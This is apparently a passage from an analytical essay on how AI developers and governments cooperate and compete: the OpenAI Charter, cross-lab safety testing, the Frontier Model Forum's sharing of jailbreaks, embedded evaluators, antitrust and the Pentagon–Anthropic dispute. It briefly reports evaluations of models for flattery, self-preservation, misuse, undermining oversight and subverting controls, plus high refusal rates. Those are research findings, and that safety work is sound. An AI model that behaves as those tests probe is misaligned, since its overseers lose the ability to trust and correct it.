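Sometimes a government treats the common danger as a reason to oppose its rival more, because it sees the rival as a source of that danger. Bessent called a continued American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. Li calls the resulting race a prisoner's dilemma and observes that louder calls to slow down only make everyone speed up.

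A serious accident would test the argument more than any summit has. If both governments could see that a criminal group or a malfunction was responsible, they would have a strong reason to share what they knew. But if an AI system shut down hospitals in one country and its government could not rule out a deliberate attack by the other, the accident could end the talks or lead to retaliation before anyone used the channel.

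## How AI developers treat their rivals

Companies that build frontier models worry about accidents too, and some of them began exchanging warnings more than a year before the American and Chinese governments agreed to do the same. They have also tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and sold each other computing power. But they compete for the same customers and engineers, and sometimes block competitors from using their products.

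### Applying the seven conditions to companies

A government could threaten a nuclear programme with sanctions or an air strike. An AI developer can refuse to sell to a rival, sue it or ask officials to act against it, but it cannot lawfully use force. A developer that leaves a rival alone may therefore be unable to stop the rival's progress rather than willing to accept it.

| Condition | Nearest equivalent among companies | Where the comparison fails |
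|---|---|---|
| Prevention has failed | Several developers already have frontier models | No developer had a lawful way to prevent this |
| Shared adversary | Criminals who misuse models, and imitators who copy them | A rival's stronger model gives little protection against either |
| Alliance ties | Industry bodies and common investors | Members have no duty to defend one another |
| Shared intelligence | Reports of attacks and weaknesses | Companies keep their trade secrets |
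| Influence in return | Revenue, shares or data | A court can enforce a contract, but not a diplomatic favour |
| Limited risk of further spread | Terms of use that forbid copying | Engineers change employers and take their knowledge along |
| Domestic law allows help | Competition law and export controls | A government can change the law, but a company has to obey it |

The shared adversary is the hardest condition to apply to AI developers. A better French missile force helped the United States, but a better model from Anthropic takes customers from OpenAI and does little to protect OpenAI from hackers. An accident at one developer, however, can bring public anger and new laws on all of them. Like the United States and China, companies therefore have more reason to make a rival's AI safer than to make it stronger, unless the rival pays.

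Some rival AI developers also share investors. Microsoft, for example, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. An investor with shares in two rivals would rather neither failed. But Amazon reportedly warned officials about Anthropic's models while it was one of Anthropic's largest investors, so shared ownership does not guarantee that an investor will protect a company.

Shared customers have had a clearer effect. Businesses want to connect different developers' models to their software in the same way, and in March 2025 OpenAI adopted a technical standard for doing so that Anthropic had published four months earlier.

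### OpenAI's promise to assist a competitor

OpenAI made a much more ambitious promise in its 2018 Charter, committing to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and warns that the last stage of its development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. In the terms used for governments, OpenAI promised to move directly from rivalry to assistance.

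The Charter describes a typical trigger as "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It leaves the details to case-by-case agreements and does not name anyone to estimate that chance or judge whether the other project is careful enough. It also does not define assistance, which could mean anything from lending a few safety researchers to handing over data centres.

The condition that the other project must be ahead gives OpenAI another reason it could cite for not helping. Suppose OpenAI thinks a rival has a 55 per cent chance of building AGI within two years and that its own chance is 60 per cent. The rival passes the numerical test, but OpenAI could reasonably say that the clause does not apply because OpenAI expects to build AGI first. Leading developers tend to be optimistic about their own work, so two companies could each make this promise sincerely and never help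 each other.

OpenAI later described the promise more narrowly. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* called it a clause about helping other organisations "to advance safety" instead of racing with them. In April 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set out five principles for the company in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) without repeating the clause. He wrote only that the company would at times need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further.

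Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of the promise to step aside. In June, OpenAI's public policy agenda gave that reading some support by naming the five new principles as the guide to the company's work (OpenAI, 2026). But the Charter was still on the company's website late that month, and the new principles do not mention withdrawing it. The clause's status is therefore uncertain, and there is no public record of OpenAI ever applying it to a competitor.

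The promise is an example of the commitment problem. OpenAI would have given up little by keeping it in 2018, when it had almost no products, but keeping it now would mean giving up a large business just when that business might become most valuable. No outside body is responsible for enforcing the promise, and a rival would be unwise to make plans that depend on it.

### Testing a competitor's models

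OpenAI and Anthropic have helped each other in a more limited way. In early summer 2025, each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published their results on 27 August. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* lists the tested models as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. The companies relaxed some of the models' external safeguards so that the tests would show how the models themselves behaved.

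*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's side of the work. Anthropic put both companies' models in simulated situations to see whether they would flatter users, report wrongdoing, try to preserve themselves or help people do harm. It also tested whether the models could undermine safety tests and human oversight. OpenAI's o3, which works through a problem step by step before answering, behaved better overall than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer directly, were more willing than the Claude models to help with misuse.

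OpenAI (2025) ran its own tests on the two Claude models. In tests of whether models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. VentureBeat reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic found reasoning models harder to trick into misuse than general chat models.

A company's published findings are more credible when they favour a competitor. But the two sets of results are not a fair ranking, because each company designed its tests while working on its own models and may already have fixed the faults those tests reveal.

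The exchange helped each developer with safety by identifying weaknesses that its own staff might have missed. Fixing them could also make its next model more attractive to customers. But neither company gave the other its models' weights or explained how to train a better one, and most of the models were already on sale. Each company therefore gave up little by helping, much like the American officials who told the Soviet Union about the principle of permissive action links but withheld the designs.

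The two companies were in open conflict at the time. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, which Anthropic called a breach of its terms. It said OpenAI could still use Claude for safety tests and for comparing models' performance. Anthropic thus separated safety from commercial advantage more explicitly than most governments have.

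### Warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum does the same kind of work for a larger group. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its executive director told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that these six were still its members (Meserole 2026). Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developers are not members.

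All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information in March 2025, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats from people who might exploit them, and newly discovered, potentially dangerous abilities. For example, one company might warn the others about a jailbreak that works on several models, or about a model's ability to help with biological weapons.

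The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, says members have shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum is funded by its members and does not disclose how many warnings were sent or which companies sent them, so outsiders cannot judge how much the members hold back. The Forum also says its procedures protect intellectual property. Like the incident channel planned by the United States and China, it lets rivals warn each other without sharing their technology.

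Claw Times relays an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to help one another detect Chinese competitors who copied their models by distillation. This is the Forum's most direct use against a common opponent, but the report relied on unnamed people, and only OpenAI confirmed it. If it is right, American developers have something like a shared adversary and have responded by sharing intelligence about it. They have not pooled their models or research to stay ahead of the Chinese companies.

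### Selling computing power to a competitor

Selling to a rival can strengthen it far more than giving it a safety warning can. Google sells computing power to Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models compete with its own Gemini models. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's AI chips, under an agreement worth tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic can train more capable models on those chips, so the agreement counts as capability assistance.

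Google earns revenue from selling to Anthropic even if its own models don't win customers, and it owns part of Anthropic. If Google refused to sell, Anthropic could buy more from Amazon or Nvidia, so Google would lose a large sale without doing much to slow a competitor. In terms of the earlier calculation, the gain from helping is large and opposition is unlikely to succeed. These incentives are enough to explain the sale without a shared enemy or any promise about safety.

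Anthropic is only partly independent of its suppliers. It owns its models but runs them in their data centres, and its contracts protect it only until they expire. It has reduced the risk by using several suppliers, which a country seeking chips from the United States can't easily do.

A state that helps a rival build a weapon can hope for influence, but a company that supplies a rival with computing power can also buy that rival. Cursor, a popular tool for writing software with AI, had begun to concentrate on training its own model after Anthropic's coding tool overtook it. According to Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, an agreement of April 2026 gave Cursor access to the data centres of xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. In return, xAI could use Cursor's records of how programmers edit code, and SpaceX received the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. SpaceX completed the purchase in August.

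### Limits on copying and the end of Cursor's contract

Developers also oppose rivals, mostly by controlling access to their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from training competing models on their models' answers. A competitor can ask a model millions of questions and train a cheaper model on the replies without seeing the original's weights. Developers look for and close accounts that send suspicious patterns of questions. They also hide some of a model's step-by-step reasoning, which would be especially useful to an imitator.

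These limits are hard to enforce. Someone determined to copy a model can open new accounts under other names, and a developer cannot always distinguish a company that is training a model from one that is using the service heavily for ordinary work. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms, which it describes as similar to xAI's own.

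On 28 August 2026, OpenAI cited that history as one reason for ending its contract with Cursor. It wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, and that it had to account for how customers used its forthcoming Astra model. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice available, proposed to end access on 12 November and withheld its future models in the meantime.

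OpenAI also had a commercial reason to act. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision helps Codex, OpenAI's own coding product, by weakening a leading competitor. But OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years, including a period when the two already competed. The change of owner therefore better explains the timing, whether OpenAI feared misuse by Musk's companies or did not want to strengthen them.

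The plan was a partial ban. According to IDC, programmers could still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor if they had their own OpenAI accounts. Cursor could no longer offer those models as part of its own service and would have no contractual right to Astra. Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Collab Following SpaceX Acquisition* reports that Cursor co-founder Michael Truell, now at SpaceX, said the companies were talking. These accounts all date from before the deadline, so they show what OpenAI intended but not whether a late deal changed it.

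OpenAI's decision could not deny Cursor an independent capability, because Cursor and its new owner had already released a model together, Grok 4.5, which every Cursor customer could use (The Next Web, 2026). Losing OpenAI's models gives them a stronger reason to improve it, just as losing American help gave Britain a reason to continue alone. The Next Web adds that European rules on switching cloud providers protect only customers who choose to leave a supplier, so they don't help a customer whose supplier cuts it off.

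### Outside evaluators and a matching pledge

The cross-evaluation covered models that were already public, but much of the danger may arise earlier, while a company is still training a model or using it internally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared them with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

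Dario Amodei presented the evaluators as the first of three steps towards slowing AI development, followed by coordination among developers in democratic countries and then coordination with authoritarian governments. The evaluators come first because a company that agrees to slow down needs a way to know that its rivals have slowed down too. Altman responded that he agreed about the pace and that OpenAI would adopt evaluators with the same kind of access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

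In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations on 16 November. The organisations will mostly study alignment, or whether an AI system does what its developers intend.

| Organisation | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to |
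| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Access as agreed; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks on site; OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | How models behave during training | "Deep access", without a public definition; findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

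Under these terms, evaluators see less than an employee could. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages. She thought conversations with staff were essential because employees "help you find your blind spots". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

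OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also reports an important protection. Apollo is allowed to publicly explain the limits on its work, so readers will know if OpenAI kept it away from something relevant. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators and their planned work, despite being a critic of the terms.

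It is unclear to what extent OpenAI acted because of Anthropic's example. Altman made his pledge in response to Amodei's, but by November OpenAI was also under pressure over the Hugging Face attack. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California had just sued OpenAI. OpenAI linked the agreements to the voluntary accord that it and other companies had signed at the White House in September, which called for independent assessments.

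By inviting evaluators, each company has made its own conduct easier to check, which could make a later agreement possible, but neither has accepted or assisted the other's capability. An evaluator with full access also creates the kind of disadvantage that Patell and Guest look for, since it mainly hurts a company that breaks its promises. A company that chooses what its evaluator can see avoids much of that disadvantage, so rivals learn less from its invitation.

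### Competition law and agreements on pace

Antitrust law might prevent developers from agreeing on a slower pace, even if they trusted each other's evaluators. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", without examining their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the agreement's benefits.

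Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that competition law might prevent the coordinated and verified pause Anthropic has suggested. If the leading developers agreed to delay their next models, customers would have to keep buying the existing ones, and no developer would have to fear a better product from a rival. A court could see this as an agreement to limit output, which is usually illegal per se.

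A good motive may not make the agreement lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court said that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the association could not defend its ban by claiming that competition was dangerous. AI developers who said that a race was unsafe would be making a similar argument.

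The form of the coordination matters. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for developers to stop work when a model shows dangerous abilities, compares four versions:

- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions.
- Developers hire the same auditor and all pause if any one model fails its tests.
- The law requires developers to run tests and pause if they find dangerous abilities.

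The second and third versions carry the greatest legal risk because they depend on an agreement between competitors. A company may lawfully slow down on its own or because the law requires it. That helps explain why Amodei made a unilateral promise first and called for government support for the rest. In November he proposed legislation that would include limits on how quickly AI may improve itself.

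Safety research carries less antitrust risk, though companies could still worry about a lawsuit. An article in Lawfare proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission promise in guidance to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. It also discusses new laws that would protect responsible cooperation. Until such protections exist, a company's lawyers have a reason to keep exchanges narrow, as the Frontier Model Forum does.

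Competition law works differently from the Atomic Energy Act, which kept the United States from helping an ally's weapons programme. Competition law lets Google sell chips to Anthropic for a more powerful model, but it may stop the two companies from agreeing to train that model more slowly. It could also make the OpenAI Charter harder to carry out, since a case-by-case agreement to "stop competing" with a rival is the kind that competition authorities investigate.

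### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments can also resist a developer's independence. By early 2026 the Pentagon was using Anthropic's Claude on classified systems and wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two of these uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. In February Anthropic refused a demand from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to remove its restrictions on them.

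On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. The government argued that a model which refused an order during an operation could lead to deaths. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use.

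The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about control over a capability that the Pentagon used but did not own. The Pentagon was in much the same position as an ally that depends on American models, and it similarly concluded that a supplier able to set conditions is a risk. Anthropic answered that a developer may choose what it sells. The Pentagon could have accepted the limits or bought from someone else without punishing the company.

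OpenAI defended its rival Anthropic's freedom to refuse the Pentagon, but it also took the business that the refusal had made available. It agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks just as Hegseth was moving against Anthropic. Altman also said he opposed the designation and asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the terms OpenAI had obtained.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the first was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She permanently blocked it and the wider measures against the company. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

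A month later, on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how both rulings can stand. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person", so the appeals court did not require a hostile motive. The dissenting judge thought the court should have required one.

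The courts also disagreed about why Hegseth had acted. Lin thought he was punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly, but the majority in Washington attributed his decision to the company's refusal to accept a contract term. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out weaknesses in the government's case. Anthropic had later resolved the refusals, and the government had abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

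The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

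Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, a figure no court has confirmed. It kept its restrictions and its other customers, and Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November. The Pentagon could deny the company military contracts but could not make it change its terms. If the Pentagon later bought Claude again with the two restrictions still in the contract, it would be accepting the developer's independence.
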